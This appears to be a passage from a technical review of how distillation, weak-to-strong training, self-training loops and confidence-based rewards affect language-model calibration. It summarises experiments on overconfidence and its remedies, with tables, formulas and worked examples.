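The final proposition is about how developers select contexts. They use correct demonstrations and successful attempts rather than a random sample. Zhang and colleagues assume that such contexts raise the average chance of success above μ(x) on some questions and never lower it, and they conclude that the student's target is too high on average. If a developer kept only the contexts that give 90% in the example above, the target would be 90% for a student that is right 60% of the time.

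This conclusion is almost a restatement of the assumption, but the assumption is realistic. It also describes a problem that is harder to fix than missing information. A different loss could stop the student from becoming too sharp, but if every context is helpful, even a perfect average of the teacher's confidence is too high.

None of the propositions shows that the calibration gap will grow during training. Distillation also makes the student more accurate, and the proofs don't establish whether confidence or accuracy will rise faster.

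### Confidence rises, but accuracy rises more

Zhang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on a tool-use task, in which the model picks a function and fills in its arguments. The models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 1. These are the results for SDFT, with the gap in percentage points:

| Model and task | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
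|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% → 97.2% | 31.0% → 49.1% | +58.7 → +48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% → 99.6% | 64.7% → 67.6% | +32.4 → +32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1% → 88.2% | 33.8% → 45.2% | +49.3 → +43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% → 98.1% | 54.4% → 67.6% | +36.7 → +30.5 |

Distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in every row of the paper's own figures, although its text says that distillation widens the gap. Confidence rose each time, but accuracy rose more. The same happened in all four comparisons with SDPO. In the most extreme one, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions rose from 31.0% to 80.6% and its gap shrank to 12.9 points.

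This counts as correction under the definition used so far, but the models started out so confident that the gap between confidence and accuracy had little room to grow, as in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues. Qwen3-8B's gap on the science questions started at 58.7 points. Once the model answered 49.1% of them correctly, its gap couldn't exceed 50.9 points even at 100% confidence. In six of the eight comparisons, the gap could not have widened no matter how training changed confidence.

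We can avoid this ceiling by comparing the model's doubt, 100% minus its mean confidence, with its error rate. For a calibrated model, the two are equal on average. On science questions, SDFT cut Qwen3-8B's doubt by almost three quarters, from 10.3% to 2.8%, but its error rate by only about a quarter, from 69.0% to 50.9%. Doubt fell by a larger proportion than errors in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-8B on science questions with SDPO, where accuracy improved greatly.

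Tests on a task the model had not trained on give clearer evidence, because accuracy changed less there. After SDFT on one task, the gap between confidence and accuracy on the other task widened in all four cases, though in three of them by only about half a point. In the fourth, Olmo-3-7B trained on tool use, and its confidence on science questions rose from 83.1% to 90.3% while its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%, widening the gap by eight points.

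It's less clear that the overconfidence comes from the privileged teacher, which had seen the solution. Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, which rewards right answers and uses no teacher. If copying the privileged teacher were the main cause, SDPO should have been worse calibrated than GRPO. But SDPO had a lower calibration error (ECE) in three of four comparisons, for example 0.286 against 0.353 for Olmo-3-7B on science questions. SDPO's higher accuracy on those questions may explain part of the difference.

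The paper also links distillation to overconfidence in commercial models, and calls the pattern a scaling law of miscalibration. Under SDFT, Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all ended with a mean confidence near 100%. The commercial models varied much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a mean confidence of 99.7% and an accuracy of 71.9% on the science questions, but for Claude Opus 4.6 both figures were 83.8%. The developers haven't published enough about how they trained these models to tell whether distillation explains the difference.

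Giving a teacher the solution may not make it a better teacher. He, Li and Chen (2026), in *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation*, used a separate, larger model as the teacher and compared students on six mathematics tests. "Calibrating" in the title refers to adjusting the training signal, not to confidence. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, average accuracy was 49.2% before training, 50.8% after plain distillation and 49.3% when the teacher saw the solution. Qwen3-4B got worse with both methods, falling from 66.6% to 65.9% after plain distillation and to 64.0% when the teacher saw the solution.

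He and colleagues held the student's answers fixed and compared the teacher's token probabilities with and without the extra context. Adding a correct solution to the prompt shifted the probability of "maybe" and "however" by more than about 1% in 97% of the places where those words occurred, but shifted the probability of digits that much in fewer than 10% of places. The shift for "maybe" and "however" was typically a factor of almost two. Much of the effect did not depend on whether the context was correct. When the prompt contained a final answer, a right one and a wrong one moved the teacher's probabilities in the same direction at 89% of the tokens that both affected.

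A student of this teacher therefore gets a strong signal about words that express doubt or a change of mind, and much of that signal doesn't depend on evidence. The shifts could add or remove hedges, and the comparison of students measured accuracy rather than calibration. But the findings show how a teacher's context could change how sure a student sounds without making it any better at mathematics.

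### Replacing the teacher's confidence

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), lets the student copy the teacher's reasoning but not its confidence. For each training question, the student makes eight attempts and a checker counts how many are right. If five are right, the program replaces the stated confidence with 0.625, both in the student's answer and in the privileged context that the teacher sees. Training then continues with the same loss. The program keeps repeating the measurement, so the target rises as the student improves.

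The table compares ordinary distillation with the version that uses measured confidence.

| Model, task and method | Accuracy | Gap (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science, SDFT | 49.1% → 50.0% | +48.1 → −11.8 | 0.49 → 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use, SDFT | 67.6% → 70.6% | +32.0 → −0.7 | 0.32 → 0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, SDFT | 45.2% → 44.8% | +43.0 → +8.1 | 0.43 → 0.18 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use, SDFT | 67.6% → 72.1% | +30.5 → +17.0 | 0.30 → 0.18 |
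| Qwen3-8B, science, SDPO | 80.6% → 80.3% | +12.9 → −3.3 | 0.16 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use, SDPO | 66.2% → 70.9% | +31.1 → −5.7 | 0.30 → 0.13 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, SDPO | 63.0% → 64.0% | +31.9 → +22.7 | 0.29 → 0.24 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use, SDPO | 68.0% → 67.6% | +30.5 → +11.0 | 0.31 → 0.18 |

ECE fell in every row, with little loss of accuracy. Discrimination also improved. After ordinary SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B almost always stated 100% confidence, so a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs. With measured confidence, the figure was 55.5%. In one example, a user asked for a Bible verse, and both versions of the model added optional arguments that made the function call wrong. The ordinary version stated a confidence of 1.00, and the measured-confidence version stated 0.10.

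The Brier-based reward described earlier also lowered ECE, but it produced a less accurate model than CaOPD and SDPO did. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.143 and an accuracy of 65.8% with the Brier-based reward, compared with 0.141 and 80.3% with CaOPD and SDPO.

The remedy can overshoot and make the student underconfident. In the first row, the student was right half the time but stated 38% confidence on average, so a filter with a confidence cut-off would discard many of its right answers. On tool use with SDFT, Qwen3-8B's gap was only −0.7 points but its ECE was 0.23, so much of its remaining overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out in the average.

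The improvement didn't always carry over to new tasks. When Qwen3-8B was trained on tool use and tested on science questions, CaOPD lowered its ECE from 0.60 to 0.36. When it was trained on science and tested on tool use, ECE was 0.33 with ordinary SDFT and 0.31 with CaOPD. The model again stated about 95% confidence but was right 65% of the time.

CaOPD's main drawback is the extra computation. SDFT normally needs one attempt per question, so CaOPD adds eight more. SDPO already generates several attempts, so the program only has to check them. With only one to four attempts, the students remained overconfident, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to targets that are too coarse. With a single attempt, the target is always 0 or 1. A student that is right 60% of the time then gets a target of 1 more often than 0, and if it outputs the more likely value, it will always output 1.

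CaOPD also depends on the checker. If the checker were the lenient judge from earlier, CaOPD would teach the student to state the share of its answers that the judge passes, not the share that are right. Where no checker exists, Zhang and colleagues compare the student's attempts with an answer from the teacher, which has seen the privileged context. This worked almost as well for Qwen3-8B with SDFT. The ECE on science questions was 0.271 with the teacher's answer and 0.266 with a checker, and on tool use it was 0.240 and 0.228.

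Finally, the remedy changes only the stated confidence. The loss on the reasoning tokens stays practically the same, so any excess sharpness in their probabilities remains. The remedy would probably help little in a pipeline that measures confidence by token probabilities or by agreement among samples.

### A teacher weaker than its student

Developers may also want a small model to teach a larger one, for instance because the small model is cheaper to run on millions of examples. Researchers study this as *weak-to-strong generalization*, mainly as a stand-in for people someday supervising models more capable than themselves.

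Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a bound on how far the student's calibration can be from the teacher's:

|M(student) − M(teacher)| ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−d)).

Here d is the average KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. M is the marginal calibration error, which sums the mismatch between probability and outcome over all classes. It ranges from 0 to 2, and with two classes it is twice the ECE.

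Suppose d is 0.01, roughly the divergence between a teacher that says 70% and a student that says 76%. The right-hand side is then 2 × √0.00995, or about 0.20. If the teacher's M is 0.30 (an ECE of 0.15), the student's M can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50 (an ECE of 0.05 to 0.25). The student's calibration error could therefore be anywhere from a third of the teacher's to about 1.7 times as large.

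At d = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 0.02, and the student's ECE must lie between 0.14 and 0.16. That amounts to inheritance, but it requires a very close match, with the student assigning about 70.6% where the teacher assigns 70%. Because of the square root, the divergence must be a hundred times smaller to make the bound ten times tighter. Once d exceeds about 0.023, roughly the gap between 70% and 79%, the bound for this teacher no longer rules out a perfectly calibrated student.

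Whether the bound holds also depends on how we measure calibration. Suppose a teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.65 on every question, and "yes" is right for 65% of them, so the teacher is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.651 whenever it is right and 0.649 whenever it is wrong. The divergence between the two models is tiny, but "yes" is always right at 0.651 and always wrong at 0.649, so the student's exact calibration error is large enough to break the bound. Sorting answers into bins hides this error because both values fall into the same bin. The bound is therefore safer as a guide to binned calibration error, which researchers usually report.

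Yao and colleagues tested their theory on the GPT-2 models from 2019 and on Pythia models with at most a billion parameters. The models learned to predict which of two responses to a prompt was more harmless, so they were in effect small reward models. The teachers were trained on one set of 4,000 pairs and then labelled a second set to train the students. A third set was used for testing.

Better teachers produced more accurate students, but the student's ECE fell and then rose as the teacher grew. Larger students also tended to have higher ECE. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which a larger teacher may be worse calibrated but easier for the student to match. This fits the bound, but the bound is loose enough that many other patterns would too. The models are also far smaller and older than any a developer would train today, and they chose between two responses rather than writing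 text.

### Helping a student disagree with its teacher

The same paper has a similar bound for the student's error. If a student closely imitates its teacher, its error must stay close to the teacher's, so a student has to disagree with a weak teacher to do better.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had already built a loss function for this purpose at OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the weakest of which were about as capable as GPT-2. On 22 yes/no language tasks, they trained each student on the probabilities a weak teacher assigned. They then measured how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on true labels this student closed. If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on true labels would score 90%, a student that scores 75% has closed half the gap.

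Students usually did better than their teachers, but they also copied some of the teachers' mistakes. In some cases, longer training made them worse, because they began to fit the errors in the labels. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for trusting itself:

L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, h).

CE is the cross-entropy loss, f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and w is the teacher's. The student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1, is h, with the threshold set so that half of each batch rounds to 1. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

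This is the same as training the student towards a single target, (1 − α)w + αh, where w is the teacher's probability and h is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.4, the student gives 0.8 and α is 0.75. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. The student therefore keeps its answer and its probability rises slightly, whereas training without the extra term would pull it down to 0.4 and reverse the answer.

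With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example with scores of 60% and 90%, that would raise the student's score from 67.5% to 84%. The student improved mainly because it copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The loss helped little or did harm when teacher and student were close in ability, and on some datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels.

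The formula also shows how the loss could make the student overconfident. At α = 0.75, every target is either at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. If the teacher's probability is 0.5, the target is 0.875 or 0.125, depending on which answer the student favours. That is appropriate if the student is right on 87.5% of such questions, but 27.5 percentage points too confident if it is right on only 60%. The loss protects the student from a weak teacher's errors by training it towards its own answers, even when they are wrong.

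Burns and colleagues judged the loss by accuracy. They also found that their weak teachers' labels were typically well calibrated, so their experiments provide little evidence about whether students inherit overconfidence. Yao and colleagues later measured the student's calibration, but they trained with a plain KL loss and no confidence term. Neither study shows whether a student can get the accuracy gain from the confidence term without becoming overconfident. Reporting ECE on the student's answers alongside accuracy, separately for questions where it disagrees with its teacher, would test this.

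### Students that act as agents

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching, running code and editing files. Developers often distil agents into smaller models that are cheaper to run. For these models, the confidence that matters most is the probability that the whole task will succeed. Calibrated confidence in each step isn't enough to work this out, because it also depends on whether the steps tend to fail together. If a task requires two steps and each is right 90% of the time, the task succeeds 81% of the time when failures are independent, but 90% when both steps always fail together.

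*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), defines the *calibration-transfer gap* as how badly calibrated a method for predicting success can be on the student's runs when it is well calibrated on the teacher's. One source of error is that the student's small mistakes lead it into situations the teacher rarely met, and these mistakes add up over longer tasks. Another is that the student is less able to recover even from situations that both would meet.

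A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If a task has 20 independent steps, a teacher that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the whole task 82% of the time, while a student that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it 54% of the time. If the student inherited the teacher's 82% confidence, it would overestimate its success rate by 28 points, even though it is only two points less accurate per step.

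On-policy distillation might reduce this gap, because the student trains on situations that it reaches itself. But among the 120 papers at the core of their survey, Lin and colleagues found none that checked whether a student agent's confidence in completing a task was calibrated on its own runs. The closest work distilled calibrated beliefs about single turns. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this in their tool-use experiments either, because they prompted for confidence in one action rather than in a whole task.

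Calibration isn't difficult to measure. Lin and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions by looking up articles and estimate, at every step, the probability that its final answer would be right. They could then compare 954 estimates with the outcomes. Running the same test on a teacher and its student would show how much of the teacher's calibration the student inherits.

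## Does a model grow surer each time it trains on its own answers?

A developer can train a model on its own answers over repeated rounds, without a grader or teacher. Each round could make the model more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. In the most direct experiment on this, a small model became overconfident over five rounds, but the effect was modest and came mostly from two training choices that developers can avoid.

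### Two older warnings

In *pseudo-labelling*, an image classifier learns from a few labelled images, predicts labels for many unlabelled ones, and then trains on its own predictions. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, explain that training on a wrong prediction makes the classifier more confident in it and harder to correct, which is called confirmation bias. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 labelled images gave an error rate of 11.4%. Blending pairs of images together with their labels, which discourages extreme confidence, cut the error rate to 7.2%. With only 500 labelled images, the error rate with blending was still 32.1%, so the researchers also put a minimum number of labelled images into every training batch.

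The second warning is model collapse, which differs from overconfidence. A model whose answers become less varied usually becomes surer, but it is overconfident only if its accuracy doesn't rise to match.

Collapse can also go unnoticed at first if developers watch only perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, retrained GPT-2 on its own text for ten rounds. Over the first two, its perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0 while its entropy fell from 3.48 to 2.64. Perplexity then rose to 50.1 by the fourth round and 208 by the tenth. The fall in entropy shows that the model became surer, but these figures don't compare its confidence with its accuracy.

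### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit and colleagues do make that comparison. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer trivia questions and train on its own unchecked answers for five rounds. Each round used the same questions and two training passes over the answers. They ran this loop with three random seeds and tested each model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

The researchers wanted to distinguish two properties. One is the model's overall confidence, which they call its temperature because a single temperature can correct it. The other is discrimination, which rescaling generally can't repair. Overall confidence was hard to measure in the starting model, which gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 test questions. So they calibrated the model before measuring any drift, using a temperature that turns odds of a million to one into odds of less than four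 to one.

Over the five rounds, accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.573 to 0.567. AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.704, a change small enough to be chance. But the final model's mean confidence was 0.049 above its accuracy, and this gap varied little between seeds. Without the initial calibration, ECE would have risen by only 0.015.

Accuracy also fell among the fifth of answers the model was most confident in, from 0.867 to 0.800, or about eight more mistakes in 120 answers. AUROC barely reflects this drop, because it gives every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one the same weight. A filter with a high confidence cut-off would let more mistakes through, since those are the answers it keeps.

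Confidence rose steadily while accuracy stood still, so this counts as compounding. It was slow, though, at about one percentage point per round.

### Why exact samples give no push

Self-training doesn't have to make a model surer. Suppose a model gives each possible answer y a probability p(y). Training on an answer moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(y), which makes that answer more likely. If the model draws its answers from exactly these probabilities, the average push is

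Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because ∇ log p(y) is ∇p(y) divided by p(y). The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are.

Consider a model that gives answer A 80% probability and answer B 20%. Training on A raises the log-odds of A in proportion to 0.2, which is one minus A's probability, while training on B lowers them in proportion to 0.8. The model produces A four times as often, but each B changes the log-odds four times as much, so the changes cancel on average (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0).

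This holds on average, but sampling noise can still make a model surer. Suppose a model is split 50/50 between two answers, and training on one sampled answer moves it to 60/40 in favor of that answer. Averaged over the two possible samples, each answer still has a probability of 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in either case. If each answer is right half the time, the model is now also overconfident. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that this noise lowers expected entropy at every step, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters across the possible updates. That condition may not always hold in a real network, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the effect.

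### Where the sharpening came from

The standard loop broke the zero-push condition in two ways. The first was *top-p sampling*, a common setting that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. When one token has a probability of 95% or more, the model always picks it. If A has 96% and B has 4%, B never appears, so nothing balances the pushes towards A. Training on these answers sharpens the model, so a single token reaches 95% more often. The share of tokens picked this way rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds.

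The second was training on each answer twice. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards the answer, so the answer is no longer a fresh sample from its current probabilities. Each question also had only one answer. At the extreme, if a model memorised its samples, then on questions where it used to be split 80/20 between A and B, it would become certain of A on 80% of them and certain of B on the other 20%.

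Sumit and colleagues removed each of these choices and measured the average entropy per token as the model answered the training questions. The last column gives the calibration gap on the test questions after five rounds. The two runs without truncation used one seed each, and the others used three.

| Loop | Entropy kept per round | Entropy left after four rounds | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
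| Standard (two passes, top-p 0.95) | 79.5% | 40% | +0.049 |
| No truncation | 85.6% | 54% | +0.026 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 88.1% | 60% | −0.003 |
| One pass | 94.4% | 79% | −0.017 |
| One pass, no truncation | 100.3% | 101% | −0.073 |

Repetition reduced entropy more than truncation did. Training twice on half of the answers takes as many steps as training once on all of them, yet it reduced entropy about twice as much per round, so the amount of training can't explain the whole difference. Without repetition or truncation, entropy stayed flat, as the zero-push argument predicts. The kind of random noise that Huang, Yan and colleagues describe evidently had little effect over so few rounds.

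But the model in the bottom row ended up underconfident on the test questions even though the entropy of its own answers hadn't changed, so a developer can't rely on the entropy of generated text to monitor calibration. Sumit and colleagues suggest that fitting tokens the model is already sure of raises its confidence, while fitting tokens it is unsure of lowers it.

### Sharpening on purpose

Some methods are designed to break the zero-push condition, because a sharper model can be more accurate. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sample a model's answers at a temperature below 1 and train the model on them at a temperature of 1. If the model copied the samples perfectly, each round would raise its odds of giving one answer over another to the power 1/T, where T is the sampling temperature. At T = 0.6, a model that gives one of two answers 60% of the time would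 give it 66% of the time after one round and 99.5% after five, whether or not the answer is right. Its confidence would compound, but its accuracy would improve no more than it could from lowering the temperature without training.

Real training does more than rescale, because a network uses the same parameters for every question, so learning from one answer changes its predictions on other questions. Li and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1 during training. On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-try accuracy rose to 39.5%, compared with 22.7% for the untrained model at its best overall temperature. Eight of the nine models they tested improved on a combined score, but the gain was clear for only two. When they kept both temperatures at 1 throughout, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's combined score was 44.6, close to the untrained model's 43.7 and far below the 55.0 it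 reached with cooler sampling.

A single round of training on its own answers can improve a model, even if nobody checks them. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple trained Qwen3-30B-Instruct on its own unchecked programs, which they sampled with an altered temperature and truncation. Its score on a set of competitive programming problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in five tries rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so it hadn't just settled on one solution per problem. In one run, about 62% of the samples contained no usable code, and the score still rose to 48.1%. The researchers attribute the gains to how training treats different places in a program. Many places allow only one correct token, and training removes the unlikely alternatives there, while leaving several options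 open where the program could reasonably continue in different ways.

Both papers judge success by accuracy. If accuracy rises by 13 points, confidence can rise by as much without widening the calibration gap. In the loop that Sumit and colleagues studied, accuracy stayed flat, so every increase in confidence was overconfidence. (Methods that reward a model directly for being confident give up the zero-push condition entirely.)

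### What the remedies do

Several remedies for collapse are meant to curb overconfidence, although their developers didn't test whether they do. In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that models are too sure of text they wrote themselves and that training on it creates a feedback loop. Their *truncated cross-entropy* sets the loss to zero for any token the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9, so the model learns only from tokens it is less sure of. In their tests, this method let models with about a billion parameters go through 2.3 times as much retraining before accuracy on a test of remembered facts fell below 75%, although they give the factor as 1.7 in the paper's conclusion.

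Truncated cross-entropy fits the explanation above well. Every token that top-p sampling picks automatically has a probability of at least 0.95, so a threshold of 0.9 removes all of those tokens from the loss, along with some the model is nearly as sure of.

Other remedies change the loss more gradually. An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for spreading its probabilities. The *focal loss* multiplies the usual loss on a token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for that token. With γ = 2, a token at 0.5 keeps a quarter of its weight and a token at 0.9 keeps a hundredth. The focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule. If one of two answers is right 80% of the time, the model minimizes the focal loss with γ = 2 by giving that answer only about 63%, so we expect this loss to lower confidence too far.

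Sumit and colleagues put these remedies into their loop, along with training on two samples per question and replacing half of each round's answers with reference answers. Accuracy stayed between 0.563 and 0.569 in every case.

| Training | Calibration gap | AUROC | Accuracy on surest fifth | ECE, old temperature | ECE, label-free temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
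| One pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two samples, no truncation | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Training for one pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus each kept the model's overall confidence close to its accuracy. None clearly improved AUROC, but one pass and truncated cross-entropy partly preserved the reliability of the model's most confident answers. One pass also needs the least compute of the three, since it halves the training.

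The focal loss and the second sample improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. With the focal loss, accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers rose above its starting level of 0.867. Part of the improvement in discrimination may come from learning less from each answer, because training on a random half of the answers also raised AUROC, to 0.721. Three seeds are too few to separate this effect from the effects of the focal loss and the second sample themselves.

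Reference answers, the standard defence against collapse, overshot the most. They often differ from the model's own answers, so training on them raises the probability of tokens that previously had low probability. They would look like the best remedy in the table if judged by the uncalibrated model's ECE, which fell by 0.072, but that model started out so overconfident that anything that lowered its confidence looked like an improvement.

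### Recalibrating without labels

The final column of the table shows the results with a new temperature chosen without labels. The researchers pick the temperature at which the final model's average entropy on the test questions equals that of the calibrated starting model. In all but one of the loops they tried, this gave an ECE within 0.010 of that from a temperature fitted on labels. The exception was label smoothing, which trains on slightly softened targets and probably changes the shape of the model's probabilities as well as their spread. The method also worked on Qwen3-8B. After training on reference answers alone, that model had an ECE of 0.247 with the old temperature, 0.057 with the label-free one and 0.059 with the one fitted on labels.

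The method still needs labels once, to calibrate the starting model. It also assumes that the right amount of confidence hasn't changed, which was reasonable here because accuracy stayed flat. If self-training had raised accuracy by 13 points, as it did for the programming model, matching the old entropy would probably have left the model underconfident.

For the standard loop, ECE was 0.090 both before and after the new temperature was applied, compared with 0.074 for the calibrated starting model. The evidence for label-free recalibration therefore comes from the loops that drifted far, such as the one trained with focal loss, where ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.094.

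Sumit and colleagues recommend combining this kind of recalibration with a loss that improves discrimination. After recalibration, the focal loss had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for standard training. Its ECE was no better than that of the standard loop, so the combination improves the ranking but doesn't make the probabilities more accurate. Mixing in reference answers, where they are available, and then recalibrating gave the lowest ECE in the table (0.074) but a smaller gain in AUROC.

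These comparisons of remedies all used one model with 1.7 billion parameters and measured its confidence in the letters of multiple-choice options. Confidence in longer answers could behave differently. The differences between remedies are small, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The study also began with another hypothesis, that calibration would get worse before accuracy did. Results from one seed supported it, and results from two were inconclusive. The loop had no outside source of information, such as a test suite. Most developers add one, and the experiment can't show how the remedies would work alongside it.

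### Keeping only the surest answers

A model with no outside grader could filter its answers by its own confidence. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that errors grow exponentially when models train on their own output without enough real data. They also prove that filtering by internal confidence can prevent this growth, even when all the data are synthetic.

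Sumit and colleagues tried a simple filter, training the model on the half of each round's answers it was most confident in. The model ended with a calibration gap of +0.046, compared with −0.003 when it trained on a random half for the same number of steps. It also kept less entropy per round with the filter, 83.0% against 88.1%. So choosing the most confident answers cancelled the benefit of training on fewer answers. They used only one seed and one selection rule in this experiment, and they call the result a warning.

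The proof and the experiment are compatible, partly because their filters differ. Fu and colleagues score several candidate answers to each question with the original model, which never changes. The experiment used one answer per question, and the scorer changed along with the model, so the model's growing confidence affected which answers were selected. Filtering also removed the questions the model was least sure of, which might otherwise have lowered its confidence.

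Even a fixed scorer wouldn't guarantee calibration, because a method that prevents collapse can still produce overconfidence. Suppose the original model is calibrated and gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%. If it writes eight candidates and keeps the one with the highest probability, it will keep A almost every time. A student trained on the result would be nearly certain of A, which is right only 70% of the time. The student would never drift further from the original model's preferences, but it would be overconfident by almost 30 percentage points. Yi and colleagues report a similar result for outside verifiers, where filtering moves a model towards the verifier's own judgements.

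A model can also check its answers by reasoning about them instead of relying on their probability. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model writes several solutions to a problem, checks them itself and trains on those that pass. This could remove some confident mistakes that a probability cut-off would keep, but any mistake the model also makes when checking would pass in every round.

### Revising answers without retraining

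Confidence can also rise when a model repeatedly revises its answers without training in between. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two models to answer MMLU questions, write feedback on their own answers and revise them over several rounds. The models were Llama-2-7B-chat, from 2023, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. In one variant, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on examples of self-correction, but in the others the weights never changed.

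With plain prompting, Llama 2 became less accurate over the rounds and its ECE rose, so lost accuracy explains part of its growing gap. The DeepSeek model's ECE started higher and stayed high, even though longer reasoning made its answers more accurate. In both models, high-confidence answers were less reliable by the fifth round, much like the surest fifth of answers in the self-training loop. Judging an answer in its own turn of the conversation may contribute, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this placement alone raises confidence.

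The paper then compares calibrating before the first revision, after every revision, and once at the end. Its abstract recommends calibrating after every revision, but its introduction, results and conclusion all favour calibrating once at the end, which gave the lowest ECE. Calibrating after every revision left ECE relatively high. For Llama 2, calibrating after every revision or only at the start led to a much higher ECE than not calibrating at all.

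Calibrating at the start probably fails for the same reason that the original temperature became outdated in several of the self-training loops. It's harder to explain why calibrating after every revision does badly, because that schedule also ends with a calibration. Huang and colleagues suggest that the revisions between calibrations weaken their effect. Or each calibration may have changed the revisions that followed it. This would fit the differences in accuracy between the three schedules, since rescaling a model's probabilities can't by itself change its most likely answer.

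## What happens when a model's own confidence is the reward?

Supervised training on a model's own answers can make it more confident by accident, through truncated sampling and repeated passes over the same text. Other methods increase confidence deliberately by using it as the reward in reinforcement learning. They often raise accuracy at first, because a model's most probable answer tends to be right more often than its others. But a model can also earn more reward by becoming more confident in a wrong answer, and accuracy usually collapses if training continues for long on many problems.

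### Certainty and agreement as rewards

A *certainty reward* scores a response by how sure the model was while writing it. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced a method called RENT that uses negative entropy:

r(y) = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v).

Here T is the number of tokens in the response and p_t(v) is the model's probability for token v at position t. A model that splits its probability evenly between two tokens at every position gets a reward of −0.69. A 90/10 split gives −0.33, and complete certainty gives zero, the maximum.

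An *agreement reward* compares several responses to the same question. The model writes N responses, a program extracts their final answers, and

r(y) = 1 if y gives the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers call picking the most common answer majority voting, even when that answer has less than half the votes. It works only where a program can compare final answers, such as numbers, but a program can compute entropy even for an essay.

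Neither reward needs an answer key, so both are attractive for problems that nobody has solved yet or that cost too much for experts to label. But neither reward distinguishes a confident right answer from a confident wrong one.

### From 60% to 97% in three rounds

Suppose 60% of a model's samples give answer A, so A wins the vote and earns a reward of 1. As with reward models, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. If p is A's share of the samples, its new share is

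p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of A by e, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 1.5 to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1, so A's share rises from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97%, whether A is right or wrong.

This assumes that each round penalises moving away from the previous round's model. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, A's share would stop at 80%. The formula also gives the best policy for each round's reward, while real training takes smaller steps.

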